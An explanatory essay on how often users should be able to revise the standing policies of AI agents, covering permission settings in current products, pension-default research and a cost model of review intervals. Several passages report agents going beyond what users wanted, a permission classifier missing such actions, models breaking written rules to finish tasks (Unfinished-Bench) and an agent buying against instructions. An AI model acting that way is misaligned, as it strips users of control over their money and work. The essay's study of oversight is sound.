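# How often users should be able to revise the standing policies of their AI agents

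## What are standing policies, and how can users change them today?

An AI agent is a program that carries out tasks on a person's behalf. Current agents run on large language models, and they search, write, send messages, edit files and, increasingly, spend money. Users who give an agent a week of errands cannot watch every step, so they tell it in advance how much it may spend, whom it may deal with and when it must ask them. A standing policy is an instruction of this kind, a permission or limit that the agent applies to many later actions until someone changes it.

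Users need to change policies when their circumstances change or when they got the policy wrong the first time. Most products come close to letting them change any policy at any time with one tap. This has many advantages, but a limit that users can lift in a second offers them little protection when a seller is pressing for a quick decision, and a promise based on a policy is less reliable if the policy may be gone by morning. It is therefore unclear how often users should be able to change their policies, how much effort a change should take, and how long they should have to wait for it.

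A user might leave the household shopping to an agent and set three policies. The agent may spend at most €200 a week. It may buy only from sellers on an approved list, which includes a supermarket, a pharmacy and a hardware shop. It must ask before making any non-refundable purchase.

### Approving, stopping, overriding and revising

Users can approve an action, stop the agent or override a policy without revising any policy. Suppose the agent is about to order a shelf that the hardware shop cuts to size and will not take back. The third policy requires it to ask first. If the user says yes, that approves only this purchase, and the agent will ask again next time. If the user stops the agent before a holiday, all three policies still apply when it starts again. If the user tells it to spend up to €280 in the week of a birthday party, that is an override, and the cap returns to €200 on Monday.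 Raising the cap to €250 from now on is a revision, because it changes the policy itself.

These distinctions are not always clear in practice. A user who overrides the cap every week has in effect revised it. Software has trouble with them too, as Anthropic found with Claude Code, its agent for programmers. Claude Code has an "auto mode" in which a second model, a classifier, decides in the user's place whether an action may go ahead. *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, a March 2026 post by Anthropic, reports a test on 52 real actions in which the agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. The classifier let 17% of them through. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognised the danger but read too much into something the user had said or approved earlier. For instance, it took a request to tidy up a proposed code change as consent to overwrite the project's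 history. The sample is small and comes from one company's staff, but it shows that a classifier can mistake consent to one thing for consent to a wider class of things.

### What a designer can vary

Whoever builds the controls for the household's €200 cap has four choices to make.

Standing policies differ in how often the user can change them. A cap might be open to revision at any moment, or only on the first of the month. The revision interval is the time between these opportunities. The term also covers the time between the changes a user actually makes, which can be far longer. If a user could change the cap every minute but hasn't done so since spring, the permitted interval is a minute and the actual interval is months.

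Revising a policy also involves friction, which is the time, effort, money or waiting it requires. A single keystroke adds hardly any, while a buried menu, a warning to click through, a fingerprint scan or a fee adds more.

A designer can set an exact activation delay, which is the time between a user's request for a revision and when it takes effect. This delay is easy to confuse with a long revision interval, but the two differ in how long they can let a mistake last. Suppose the user notices on 2 March that the cap should have been €100. If caps change only on the first of the month, the agent can overspend by €100 a week until April, or about €400 in total. If the user can request a change at any time and it takes effect after 48 hours, the overspending ends on 4 March.

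The remaining choice is whether to treat loosening a policy the same as tightening it. Users loosen a policy when they give the agent more freedom, by raising the cap, adding a seller or dropping the requirement to ask, and tighten it when they do the reverse. It would be simple to build a cap that users can lower immediately but raise only after a day's delay. Changes that both loosen and tighten are harder to handle, such as swapping one approved seller for another, or raising the cap to €300 while making the agent ask about anything over €50. A product that delays loosening needs a rule for these changes.

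### Permission settings in current products

OpenAI's ChatGPT can read from and act in outside accounts that users connect to it. According to OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT*, users may see up to four permission levels. Under "Always ask", ChatGPT asks before it reads or changes anything. "Allow read actions" lets it read without asking. "Allow low-risk actions" also lets it make minor changes without asking, but it may ask for confirmation before riskier changes or refuse to make them. "Allow all actions" removes the extra prompts for every action the app supports. Users can choose one level for their whole ChatGPT account and a different one for a single connected account.

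Most people will probably meet these levels through the approval card, which appears when ChatGPT wants to do something that needs consent. The card can offer "Allow once" and "Always allow", which lets ChatGPT carry out supported actions in future without asking again. Someone who taps "Always allow" both approves the current action and revises a policy. For the household, "Allow once" would let the agent order one made-to-measure shelf, while "Always allow" would also let it make later non-refundable purchases without asking.

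Tightening a permission takes more steps than loosening it, which takes one tap at a moment when the user wants a task finished. To tighten the permission for one connected account, the user has to remember that there is something to tighten, then open Settings, find the app, open the menu beside the account, open that account's own settings, pick a level and save. OpenAI does limit loosening in some places. The account-wide menu does not include "Allow all actions", and the card does not offer "Always allow" to members of managed workspaces or for actions that need an additional safety review.

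Microsoft's code editor, Visual Studio Code, has a more finely graded version of the same thing. *Manage approvals and permissions* describes prompts with choices ranging from "Allow Once" through permission for the current session to "Always Allow", which survives a restart. Even a lasting permission granted with one click can be narrow. Permission to fetch pages from one web address does not extend to its subdomains, and permission for one kind of terminal command does not cover unrelated commands. The first time a user selects one of the more permissive levels, the user must confirm a warning, but tightening permissions requires no confirmation. A single command clears every saved approval, and the user can switch levels at any time.

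Claude Code groups its policies into permission modes, which determine what the agent may do in a session without asking. In Manual mode, it asks before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network. In auto mode, a classifier reviews actions instead. Users switch modes by pressing Shift+Tab, according to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*. They can also set more specific rules, for example by answering a prompt with "Yes, and don't ask again", an option described in Anthropic's *Configure permissions*.

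When a user enters auto mode, Claude Code drops the broadest of the user's earlier permissions, such as blanket access to the command line, and keeps the narrow ones. Anthropic explains that many users had set up the broad rules for convenience when they were approving other actions by hand, and that keeping those rules would let the most dangerous commands bypass the classifier. Claude Code itself therefore tightens the user's policy, because the circumstances that made it reasonable have changed. The classifier's standard rules also require it to block the agent from modifying its own permission settings, so that people keep control of those revisions.

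An agent's maker and the user's employer can also change standing policies. The maker sets the default, which applies when the user chooses nothing, and can change it. In March 2026 Anthropic described Claude Code as asking for approval by default. From version 2.1.283, interactive sessions in the terminal and in Visual Studio Code start in auto mode, so a user who never picked a mode may find that an update has loosened the policy. An organisation that uses Visual Studio Code can set its own default and let staff choose another level, or it can block a level, so that the option stays on the menu but does not respond. In Claude Code, a team can keep permission settings in the same shared repository as its code, so that every developer starts from the same rules and then adjusts them.

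Personal agents work for longer stretches without supervision, so their standing policies govern more of what they do. OpenAI launched its own personal agents, called Dots, in September 2026. A dot keeps working between conversations, using its own computer and any apps the user connects. Users can choose what it does alone, redirect it as it works and pause it at any time, according to OpenAI's *Getting started with your dot*. They can also write Custom Rules to set their preferences, and a separate check takes place before a dot acts, according to OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026). OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* gives an example of what a dot does on standing authority and what needs approval. Without being prompted, a dot notices that a television its user bought a few weeks ago now costs $300 less and looks up the shop's price-match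 policy. It starts the refund request only after the user approves.

Steele (2026) reports in *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases* that Amazon moved almost immediately to block Meta's rival agent, Muse, from shopping on its site. A counterpart, meaning any person, firm or agent that the user's agent deals with, has policies too. Even if the household puts Amazon on its approved list, its agent cannot buy there if Amazon blocks it.

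### Payment controls

In June 2026, Visa and OpenAI announced that they were building Visa's payment tools into OpenAI's agent system. Users would be able to set spending caps, restrict which merchants an agent may pay and require approval for purchases, according to Axios' *Visa plugs OpenAI into payments infrastructure*. These are nearly the same as the household's three policies. However, Fortune (2026) reported that the companies had not yet decided what users would see, and that Visa expected consumers to approve most purchases through a notification at first.

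ChatGPT Wallet, which OpenAI launched on 13 November for subscribers to its Pro plan in the United States, works in that cautious way. As Constantin (2026) explains in *OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be ‘safe and easy to use’*, the user stores a payment card in advance. Whenever the agent is ready to buy something, the user checks what is in the order, how much it costs and which card will pay, then approves with a face scan, a fingerprint or a similar check. The payment network then issues a token, a stand-in with its own card number, security code and expiry date, so neither the agent nor the shop sees the real card. Each approval leaves a record of what the user allowed.

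A Wallet user therefore approves purchases one by one and has no standing policy on spending to revise. OpenAI expects this to change, and Steele quotes its plan to let users pre-approve purchases within limits on spending, category or time period, again with biometric checks. The time period is important because a cap with no end date can go unrevised for years. If the authority to spend expires after a month, the user has to decide then whether to renew it.

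In *Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?*, Wagman (2026) argues that people will not and should not keep approving every purchase an agent makes. She considers an agent that needs such approval only a faster checkout button. Once people approve instructions instead of transactions, much depends on how those instructions are written down. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, a set of technical rules for purchases by agents, uses mandates, which are records of what the user asked for and approved, with a cryptographic signature that lets others verify them. Wagman, a fellow at Harvard Kennedy School who also runs a company in the field, thinks mandates are necessary but contain too little detail. In her example, an agent with $5,000 to spend on a family holiday books non-refundable flights for the wrong weekend and accepts a counteroffer from the airline's own agent that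 quietly removes the checked bags. The user had authorised every payment. Wagman wants mandates to include priorities and conditions as well as sums, such as the household's existing rule of asking before buying anything non-refundable.

Mandates also complicate revision. When a cap exists only in the agent's settings, the user can revise it by changing one number. But once shops and payment services rely on a signed record of the cap, they will keep honouring the old one until the revision reaches them.

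### Where delays occur today

Users can change most of the agent settings above immediately. They can switch Anthropic's modes with a keystroke and Visual Studio Code's levels from a menu, and OpenAI mentions no waiting period for loosening or tightening app permissions. None of these companies describes a cooling-off period (a delay or right of withdrawal that lets a person reconsider a choice) or a commitment device (an arrangement by which people restrict or penalise their own later choices). A user who wanted a one-day delay before a cap could be raised would have to find another way to get it.

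The delays that exist seem to be by-products of engineering rather than attempts to make users reconsider, and they affect stricter rules as much as looser ones. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, loads its permission rules when it starts, so a user who writes a rule by hand must restart the program, according to OpenAI's developer documentation. When the user allows a command from within the program, Codex saves the rule itself so that later runs can skip the prompt. Visual Studio Code also needs a restart before new browser sessions follow a change to the list of permitted internet domains.

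A longer lag can arise outside the agent, because a revision may take effect immediately only in the system where the user makes it. In Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026), Aashis Luitel imagines a user who tells an agent to find a shirt for under $30 but not to buy it. Weeks earlier, the same user authorised the agent's software to use an account with the retailer. The software can still present a valid access token, a digital pass that permits checkout, and the retailer cannot see today's instruction. If the agent places the order anyway, the sale goes through. Similarly, a stricter permission level for an app in ChatGPT changes when ChatGPT asks for permission, but it does not withdraw the access that the outside account has already granted. To withdraw that access, the user has to disconnect the account, as OpenAI explains.

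### Cooperation, drift and exploitability

To judge a revision rule one has to know what it does to three things.

Cooperation is conduct that leaves the parties better off than if each took its short-run gain. Imagine that the supermarket offers the household 5% off in return for its custom every week for three months. Both sides would gain. But if the user can strike the supermarket off the list on any evening, the supermarket has less reason to believe in the three months, and may not make the offer. (Cooperation is not always benign. Two sellers whose agents keep prices high together are cooperating, and the household pays for it.)

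Drift is a growing gap between what a policy makes the agent do and what the user now wants. For example, after the user has a baby, the agent might leave nappies out of Friday's order to stay within the €200 cap. A long revision interval allows the gap to widen, as does a short one if the user never reviews the policy.

Exploitability is how much another party can gain at the user's expense from knowing, predicting or changing the policy. It is the hardest of the three to place on the scale, because it can rise both when a policy is very hard to change and when it is very easy to change. If the supermarket knows that the household cannot drop it before June, it can raise prices in April. If the user can lift the cap with a tap, a seller can advertise an offer that ends in ten minutes and costs only €80 more than the cap allows.

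These aims conflict within a single arrangement, because the three-month commitment that earns the household its discount also exposes it to the April price rise. A natural compromise is to let users tighten policies at once but make them wait to loosen them. This would make the ten-minute offer less effective, but it wouldn't help secure the discount. The supermarket fears that the household will leave, and the household could still do so at once, because removing a seller from the list counts as tightening.

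A conditional policy, which states in advance how the agent responds to what a counterpart does, might resolve part of the conflict. For example, the household could tell its agent to buy from the supermarket every week as long as the usual basket costs no more than 3% above its March price. The supermarket can then rely on the commitment, and the household can leave if prices rise too far without anyone opening the settings. This policy covers the price rise, which the user saw coming, but not changes the user didn't anticipate, such as the baby.

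## How often do people change settings when they are free to?

A user who has a baby can raise the shopping cap in seconds, but may not get round to it for months.

There is little direct evidence on how often people revise the standing policies of AI agents. The best long-run evidence is about pension contributions, which work in much the same way. A worker tells an employer to put 3% of every pay packet into a retirement account, and the employer does so until the worker changes the instruction. The best recent figures on agents come from Anthropic and describe programmers who use Claude Code.

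### Why people leave a setting alone

A household may leave its cap at €200 from spring to autumn because that is still the right amount, but the settings would look the same if the amount had been wrong since May.

One reason to leave a wrong setting alone is that changing it takes effort and the gain may be small. *Smaller than We Thought?* (Choi, Laibson and colleagues, 2024) describes a model by Taha Choukhmane in which changing a pension choice costs a worker $250 in time and trouble. New workers change jobs often, and they lose some or all of the employer's contributions if they leave within two years, so at first they have little to gain from a pension. In the model, that small gain and the $250 cost are enough to explain why new hires do not join a pension by themselves and do not leave one that has enrolled them. Given what is at stake, their inaction is sensible, and the same could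 be true of a user who keeps a badly chosen cap that costs the household €2 a week.

Users may also not think about the setting at all. This is a particular risk with agents, because people use them to have less to think about. Such inattention isn't always bad. Altmann, Grunewald and Radbruch argue from a laboratory experiment, which Choi and colleagues cite, that good defaults free people's attention for other tasks.

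Procrastination is different because the user knows the cap is too low and means to change it, but every evening puts it off until the next. Economists often explain this by present bias, a tendency to give immediate effort and rewards far more weight than later ones. Five minutes in a menu tonight can then outweigh months of better shopping, and the same will be true tomorrow night. A deadline might help this user, but it wouldn't help someone who has concluded that the change isn't worth the trouble.

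Finally, people may take the default for advice. If the agent's maker filled in €200 during set-up, the user may assume that somebody worked out what a household ought to spend. Madrian and Shea (2001), in *The Power of Suggestion*, found that many workers whose employer had enrolled them automatically in a pension plan kept both the contribution rate and the investment fund that the employer had picked. They attributed this partly to inertia and partly to workers' seeing the default as investment advice.

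An agent can also give advice in words. In a randomised trial by Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin (*Who’s Aligned to Whom?*), 50 specialists in causal inference analysed a dataset with an AI agent. The agent was Claude Code, according to Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026). Four decisions in the analysis each had two defensible options, and the analysts didn't know that a coin flip determined which one the agent favoured. They chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. More than half of them later rated the final recommendation as more their own than the agent's, and only 15% mentioned the agent when they justified their choices. These were statistical decisions, not settings, but a user who asks an agent for a sensible spending cap is seeking a similar kind of suggestion and may later remember the answer as their own idea.

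### What workers did with pension defaults

Madrian and Shea studied a large American company that had required workers to sign up if they wanted to join its retirement plan, and then began to enrol new hires automatically, leaving them free to opt out. Fifteen months after the change, participation was 48 percentage points higher among new hires and 11 points higher in the company as a whole, according to a summary by Choi, Laibson and colleagues in an earlier conference volume. A substantial share of those hired under the new rule kept the default contribution rate and fund, a combination that few workers hired under the old rule had picked.

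Workers hired in different years may differ in other ways, so a randomised experiment is more convincing. Berk, Choi and colleagues (2024) report one with 7,404 employees at two British firms that offered short-term savings accounts funded from wages. Some employees had to opt in, some were enrolled unless they opted out, and the rest had to choose. Nine months later, participation was 48 percentage points higher among those enrolled by default than among those who had to opt in, and their average balance was £114 higher. At another employer, which switched from opt-in to opt-out for new hires only, the gap was also 48 points after eighteen months.

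A 2019 meta-analysis by Jachimowicz and colleagues, which combined the results of many studies of defaults, found a large average effect, according to Choi and colleagues. Effect size is usually measured by d, the difference between two groups' averages in standard deviations. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. *A meta-analytic cognitive framework of nudge and sludge* (2023) reports d = 0.58 for defaults, based on 14 observations, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.17 to 1.00. For making an option inconvenient, as friction does, it reports d = 0.67, but from only five observations and with an interval from 0.14 to 1.19. That estimate is too uncertain to help much in deciding how much friction to add to a menu.

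### The dispute over nudges

A default is one kind of nudge, a way of presenting a choice that steers people without forbidding any option. In 2022 researchers argued over whether nudges have much effect in general. Mertens and colleagues had pooled more than 440 effect sizes from over 200 studies, according to *The Effectiveness of Nudging and Its Ethical Implications*, a 2025 review. They reported an average effect of d = 0.43 and concluded that nudging works across many settings. They also found moderate publication bias, which occurs when studies that find an effect are more likely to be published than those that don't.

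Critics of Mertens and colleagues thought publication bias mattered far more than this. Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022), in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, corrected for it with a different statistical method and found no remaining evidence that nudges work. Bakdash and Marusich (2022), in *Left-truncated effects and overestimated meta-analytic means*, showed that the low end of the distribution of results was missing, probably because of substantial publication bias, and concluded that nudges have limited rather than general effects. Szaszi, Higney and colleagues (2022), in *No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions*, also rejected Mertens and colleagues' broad conclusion.

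The dispute is about an average over many different interventions, from reminder messages to the layout of canteens, and it is a good reason to distrust that average. It is a much weaker reason to doubt the results on automatic enrolment. Berk and colleagues randomly assigned thousands of people and found a gap of 48 points, which is very hard to explain by unpublished studies. A comparison by DellaVigna and Linos, which Choi and colleagues also cite, points in the same direction but doesn't settle the matter, because it left out changes of default. They found that the nudges governments had tried were less effective than those in academic journals, and they attributed 60 to 70% of the difference to publication bias.

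### What happens over several years

A study that followed workers for longer raises a more serious doubt about defaults. Choi and colleagues studied nine American firms that introduced automatic enrolment, automatic escalation or both between 2005 and 2011. Under automatic escalation, a worker's contribution rate rises by 1% of income each year unless the worker opts out. The new rules applied only to new hires, so the researchers compared 62,430 people hired in the year after a change with 55,937 hired in the year before. All could change their contribution rate at any time.

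An estimate based only on the first year, and assuming that 85% of workers would accept escalation, suggested that the policies raised saving by 2.6% of income. Accounting for workers' later behaviour reduced the estimate to 0.6%. For someone earning $50,000, the estimated increase falls from $1,300 a year to $300. Automatic enrolment alone added 0.6% of income, escalation on top of existing automatic enrolment added 0.2%, and the two together added 0.8%. These estimates come from only nine firms, so the true figures could be quite different.

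Some of this shrinkage came from workers leaving their jobs rather than revising a policy. Many left before they had earned the right to keep all of their employer's contributions, and leavers cashed out 42% of their retirement balances. But revision accounts for some of it too. Workers who had not been automatically enrolled raised their contribution rates over time and closed much of the gap with those who had. Choukhmane found the same in 46 plans. Among workers who stayed with their employer, automatic enrolment added nothing further to total contributions after the first year, because workers who had not been automatically enrolled had begun to contribute more.

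Workers also turned down many of the scheduled increases. In a wider sample of 21 plans, 43% of workers accepted the increase on the first date, 36% on the second and 29% on the third. The earlier estimate of 85% came mostly from firms where the first increase had not yet happened, so it counted everyone who hadn't opted out in advance as accepting. People seem to leave a future change alone and then act when it is about to reduce their pay. Acceptance was higher in plans run by Vanguard, an investment company, at about 60% in each of the first three years. Choi and colleagues think workers in their own sample may have noticed the dates more.

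These studies suggest that many people eventually revise a policy that doesn't suit them, but that it can take years. A two-year delay may not matter much in a pension that runs for forty years, but an agent that shops every week would place more than a hundred orders during the same delay.

The comparison with pensions is imperfect. Mistakes in an agent's policies should be easier to notice, because a household sees within days what its agent bought, while a worker sees the result of a contribution rate decades later. But an agent may have dozens of permissions, which few people could list from memory, while a pension has one contribution rate and perhaps a choice of funds.

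### Programmers revise their agents' permissions quite often

Users of Claude Code seem to change their settings much sooner than workers change their pensions. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) found that users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was above 40%. Manual approval was the default at the time, so everyone who used full automatic approval had chosen to turn it on.

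Anthropic interprets the gradual rise as growing trust, though it adds that some users may just have been setting up the product to suit them. The users with the most sessions may also have wanted more automation from the start. The figures cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions by publication must have averaged about five a day. Researchers would have to follow the same people over time to separate this explanation from Anthropic's.

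Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns (a turn is one stretch of the agent's work), compared with 5% for people who had used it for about ten sessions. Anthropic takes this as evidence that experienced users still supervised the agent, but did so by watching its work and stepping in when something went wrong instead of approving each step.

But users can interrupt an agent without revising its policies. The most common reason for interrupting, at 32%, was to supply missing technical information or correct the agent. Another 17% of interruptions came when the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 5% when the user changed the requirements partway through. Anthropic used its own model, Claude, to sort these reasons, and a wish for stricter permissions does not appear among the common ones. The interruptions are evidence that users were paying attention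 to the work, but they provide little evidence about whether anyone was reconsidering the rules.

Anthropic also points out that software is unusually easy to supervise because people can test it before they release it. Households have no similar way to test some of the purchases an agent might make for them, such as a non-refundable flight.

Anthropic's August 2026 post *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* gives more direct evidence of revision. By June, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written at least one rule allowing the agent to run shell commands (typed instructions to the computer) without asking. The share was growing by about 5 percentage points every five weeks.

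Most of these rules were very broad. About 5% of users had allowed every shell command. Another 43% had allowed the agent to run any program in a language such as Python, which is nearly as broad because the agent can write a program to do almost anything. At some point, 62% of users had bypassed permissions altogether or told Claude Code not to ask again about a shell command. Permission checks were switched off at the start of 25% of interactive sessions.

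These people were more active than pension savers, probably in large part because of how the product works. A worker can go years without thinking about a contribution rate, but a programmer who has not allowed a command gets a prompt whenever the agent tries to run it, and the prompt may offer a way to stop being asked. This creates steady pressure to loosen the policy. There is no comparable pressure to tighten it, because a rule that is too permissive causes the user no trouble until the agent does something harmful.

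Permissions are therefore likely to become looser over time, even among users who would prefer stricter ones if they thought about it. Anthropic's figures are consistent with this but do not establish it, because they count the rules users wrote and the options they chose, and the post does not report how many rules users later narrowed or deleted.

In a household, the user may be more likely to drop the approval rule than the spending cap. If the agent asks before every non-refundable purchase, it will remind the user of the rule several times a week, and the user may drop it out of irritation. After that, nothing will remind the user that the rule existed.

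### Approving without reading

People who must approve one action after another tend to stop reading what they approve, which Anthropic calls approval fatigue. Anthropic reported in March 2026 that users accepted 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts, and in August it put the figure at 97%.

A high approval rate doesn't prove that people have stopped paying attention. If 97% of the commands were harmless, a perfectly careful user would approve 97% of them. Anthropic reports that in the same product, Claude Code, users rejected 39% of the plans they were shown for a whole piece of work, so they were quite willing to say no. But this comparison is suggestive at most, because people reject plans when they would prefer a different approach, and hardly anyone has a preference about how the agent lists the files in a folder.

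Measuring attention requires knowing which prompts a careful person would refuse. Anthropic had an outside research company recruit 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the study was measuring. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The dangerous command could not run, whatever the tester did.

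Of 1,053 testers who were each asked to approve a dangerous command, only 143 (13.6%) refused. The classifier behind auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%), including 800 that testers had approved. Testers refused six that the classifier let through, and neither stopped the remaining 110.

Testers also refused fewer of the dangerous commands as a session went on, about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This is the clearest evidence in Anthropic's post that repeated asking wears down attention. However, Anthropic did not say whether the researchers randomized when the dangerous prompt appeared. If they did not, some of the decline could reflect differences between the people or tasks in long and short sessions.

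The study has other limits. The testers worked in a purpose-built environment rather than on their own projects, so they would have lost nothing if a database had been deleted. They may have assumed, correctly, that nothing bad could happen. People guarding their own work might catch much more than 13.6%. Anthropic also paid for the study and sells the alternative that did better.

Anthropic also has some evidence from real work. It had a model grade the harm in sessions that its safety systems had already flagged for review. Among the sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, and those who chose manual approval may have been doing riskier work. The comparison also leaves out all sessions that the safety systems did not flag.

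Simon Willison, a programmer who writes widely read commentary on AI tools, found the central claim convincing. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, a response with the same title as Anthropic's post, Willison (2026) accepts that confirmation fatigue is real and that auto mode is better than constantly asking people to approve actions. But he notes that auto mode would have missed 11% of the dangerous commands, and he wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's separate claims about deliberate attacks. He prefers to run agents where they cannot reach data or tools that could do harm.

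Willison's approach would make fatigue matter less, because the limit would hold however carelessly the user clicked. The household could similarly give the agent a prepaid card with €200 on it. A user who has stopped reading prompts could still approve a bad purchase, but could not lose more than the balance.

Approval prompts can still help people who read them. In its March post, Anthropic wrote that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for people who carefully approve every action, and it advised against replacing careful review with auto mode when the stakes are high. In August it still recommended that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

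### When Anthropic changed the default

Anthropic used these results to justify making auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans from 14 August 2026.

People who had never set a default mode received a notice in the product, and their new sessions started in auto mode. People who had set a different default might see a single prompt asking whether they wanted to switch. Nothing changed for users who had pinned a default or whose team administrator had set one. Customers on Enterprise plans, and those using Claude through an API or another company's cloud service, still had to opt in to auto mode. Anthropic planned to change their default later and to tell Enterprise administrators in advance. In late October it announced that auto mode would also become the default in most Claude apps on Pro, Max and Team plans.

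This arrangement protects users who had expressed a preference and changes the setting for those who had not. The distinction is sensible, but a maker cannot tell why someone has never touched a setting. A user who had read about manual approval and liked it would have had no reason to pin a setting that was already in force, so they would look the same as a user who had never heard of it.

The change would have made a good test of default effects for agents. Users could switch back with a keystroke, so the number who did so within a month and within a year would have shown how much a maker can influence users' choices by changing the default. Anthropic's post, including its October update, gives neither number.

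Even a low number would be hard to interpret, because it could mean that users liked auto mode, had not noticed it, had not got round to changing it, or thought that Anthropic knew best. The early estimates of automatic escalation in pensions counted people as accepting an increase before it had reached their pay. Users may likewise be content with auto mode until it first allows something that manual approval would have stopped.

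### Answering prompts and revising policies

People in the tester study made poor decisions when they had to make many of them, but they had to answer every prompt that appeared. A user who is free to revise a policy can go for months without deciding anything, so the freedom to change a cap at any minute does not tire anyone out. Any case for long revision intervals has to rest on something other than the tester study, such as the supermarket's wish for a three-month commitment.

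The study does count against making people reconfirm their policies often. Suppose the household's agent asked before every order whether €200 was still the right cap. The answer would nearly always be yes, and the user would want to get on with the order. The testers stopped noticing dangerous commands under the same conditions, so the user would probably keep tapping "yes" even after the baby arrived.

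The testers' results are also a reason to be wary of lasting permissions that users grant from a prompt. Someone who taps "Always allow" is often trying to finish something else and may already have approved dozens of actions. If people in that position miss most dangerous commands, they are unlikely to think hard about every later action that a permanent permission would cover. This is an inference, since the results concern single approvals, but a cautious designer could let the prompt approve only one action and offer the lasting permission later, when the user isn't waiting for anything.

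The rejected plans suggest how reviews might be improved. A plan gives users something specific to disagree with, and they rejected 39% of them. A household could receive a short account of what its policies had done, along with a proposed change. For example, it could learn that the agent had cut three orders short to stay under €200, leaving out nappies each time, and be offered a new cap of €230. That would deal with inattention, and users would have less work to put off because they would only need to accept the new figure. It would also reintroduce the problem of advice, since they might accept €230 only because the agent had suggested it.

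## How quickly does a standing policy go out of date?

If the agent sent the household a report on its policies every day, the household would soon stop reading the reports. If the agent sent one only once a year, it might buy the wrong things for months before anyone noticed. The best interval depends on how quickly policies stop matching what users want and how much effort each review takes. In a review, the user checks a policy and revises it if necessary.

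### What makes a policy drift

A standing policy can go out of date because the user's wishes change, for example when a baby arrives, or because the world changes while their wishes stay the same. If grocery prices rise by 10%, €200 buys what about €182 bought before, so a €200 cap on grocery spending becomes stricter even though no one has changed it.

Small permissions that are reasonable individually can become risky together. A user might let the agent read delivery emails in March, change delivery slots in May and reorder missing items in July. A forged email about a missing parcel could then trigger a purchase. The spread of allow-rules among Claude Code users suggests that people add such permissions readily.

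The agent's maker may replace the underlying model, so that a different model interprets the same policy. *Specifying the Delegated-Autonomy Boundary* (Arora, Vogelsang and Sharma, 2026) recommends retesting an agent's limits whenever its model changes, though it supports this with examples rather than a test. Models can differ widely in whether they follow a written rule. In *Unfinished-Bench*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) gave 12 open models office tasks that an agent could finish only by breaking a rule in an internal document. When the software pressed the models to finish, GLM 5.3 broke the rule in 1.0% of tasks and gpt-oss-120b in 89.7%. Successive versions of one product probably differ less than these two models.

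Finally, the agent's memory or instruction file may change. A colleague may edit the file, or the agent may shorten its record of a long conversation and leave out a limit the user set at the start.

When the user's wishes or prices change, revising the policy fixes the mismatch. But if the agent has lost the policy, or a new model interprets it differently, the text on the settings page may already be exactly what the user wants. A review therefore has to check the agent's actions as well as the policy's text.

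### A model of the best interval

Suppose the ideal spending cap follows a random walk, moving up or down a little each day independently of earlier days. If the daily steps have variance σ², the expected squared gap between the actual cap and the ideal one is σ²t after t days without a review. Suppose also that the household's daily loss from the mismatch is k times the squared gap, so doubling the gap quadruples the loss. A review closes the gap but takes time and attention, which we count as a loss of c.

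If the household reviews the cap every T days, the expected daily loss climbs steadily from zero just after one review to kσ²T just before the next. Its average is half of that. The reviews themselves cost c/T a day, so

average daily cost = kσ²T/2 + c/T.

Longer intervals raise the first term and lower the second. The total is smallest when the two are equal, which gives

T* = √(2c/(kσ²)).

As an invented example, suppose a review takes 15 minutes of time valued at €16 an hour, so it costs €4. Suppose also that kσ² is €0.02 per day per day, so each day without a review adds two cents to the expected daily loss. The best interval between reviews is then √(8/0.02) = 20 days.

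| Days between reviews | Daily loss from drift | Daily cost of reviews | Total per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | €0.01 | €4.00 | €4.01 |
| 10 | €0.10 | €0.40 | €0.50 |
| 20 | €0.20 | €0.20 | €0.40 |
| 40 | €0.40 | €0.10 | €0.50 |
| 180 | €1.80 | €0.02 | €1.82 |

Reviewing a policy at half or twice the best interval raises the cost by only a quarter, so a designer can do reasonably well with a rough guess. Reviewing it daily costs ten times as much as reviewing it at the best interval.

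Because of the square root, drift that is four times faster halves the best interval, to 10 days, and doubles the daily cost, to €0.80. Cheaper reviews also shorten the interval. If the agent prepares a summary and proposes a new cap, cutting the cost of a review to €1, the best interval at the original rate of drift is 10 days and the daily cost is €0.20.

The model estimates how often users should review a policy, not how often a product should let them revise it. If the product allowed changes only every 30 days, this household would pay about €0.43 a day, three cents more than at the best interval. So if policies drift slowly and steadily, users lose little by waiting up to a month to revise them. Sudden changes are the main reason to let users revise policies at any time.

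The birth of a baby is a sudden change. Suppose the policy fits until some event occurs, with probability h on any day, and then loses L a day until the next review. If events are rare compared with reviews, the average loss is about hLT/2. This has the same form as before, with hL in place of kσ². An event that happens once in 500 days and costs €10 a day gives hL = €0.02, and the best interval is again 20 days. But parents know when they have had a baby, so they have no reason to wait for the next scheduled review.

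### When reviews introduce errors

Users can also make a policy worse when they review it, for example by misreading a summary or overreacting to one expensive week. If each review replaces the last review's error with a new one of variance v, this adds kv to the daily cost however long the interval between reviews, so the best interval doesn't change.

The best interval between reviews gets longer if later reviews fail to correct the errors that earlier ones introduce, for example because each review adds a rule that nobody looks at again. Over H days, these errors raise the effective cost of a review from c to c + kvH/2. If each review adds as much variance as one day of drift, the effective cost of a review over a year is €7.65, and the best interval rises from 20 days to about 28.

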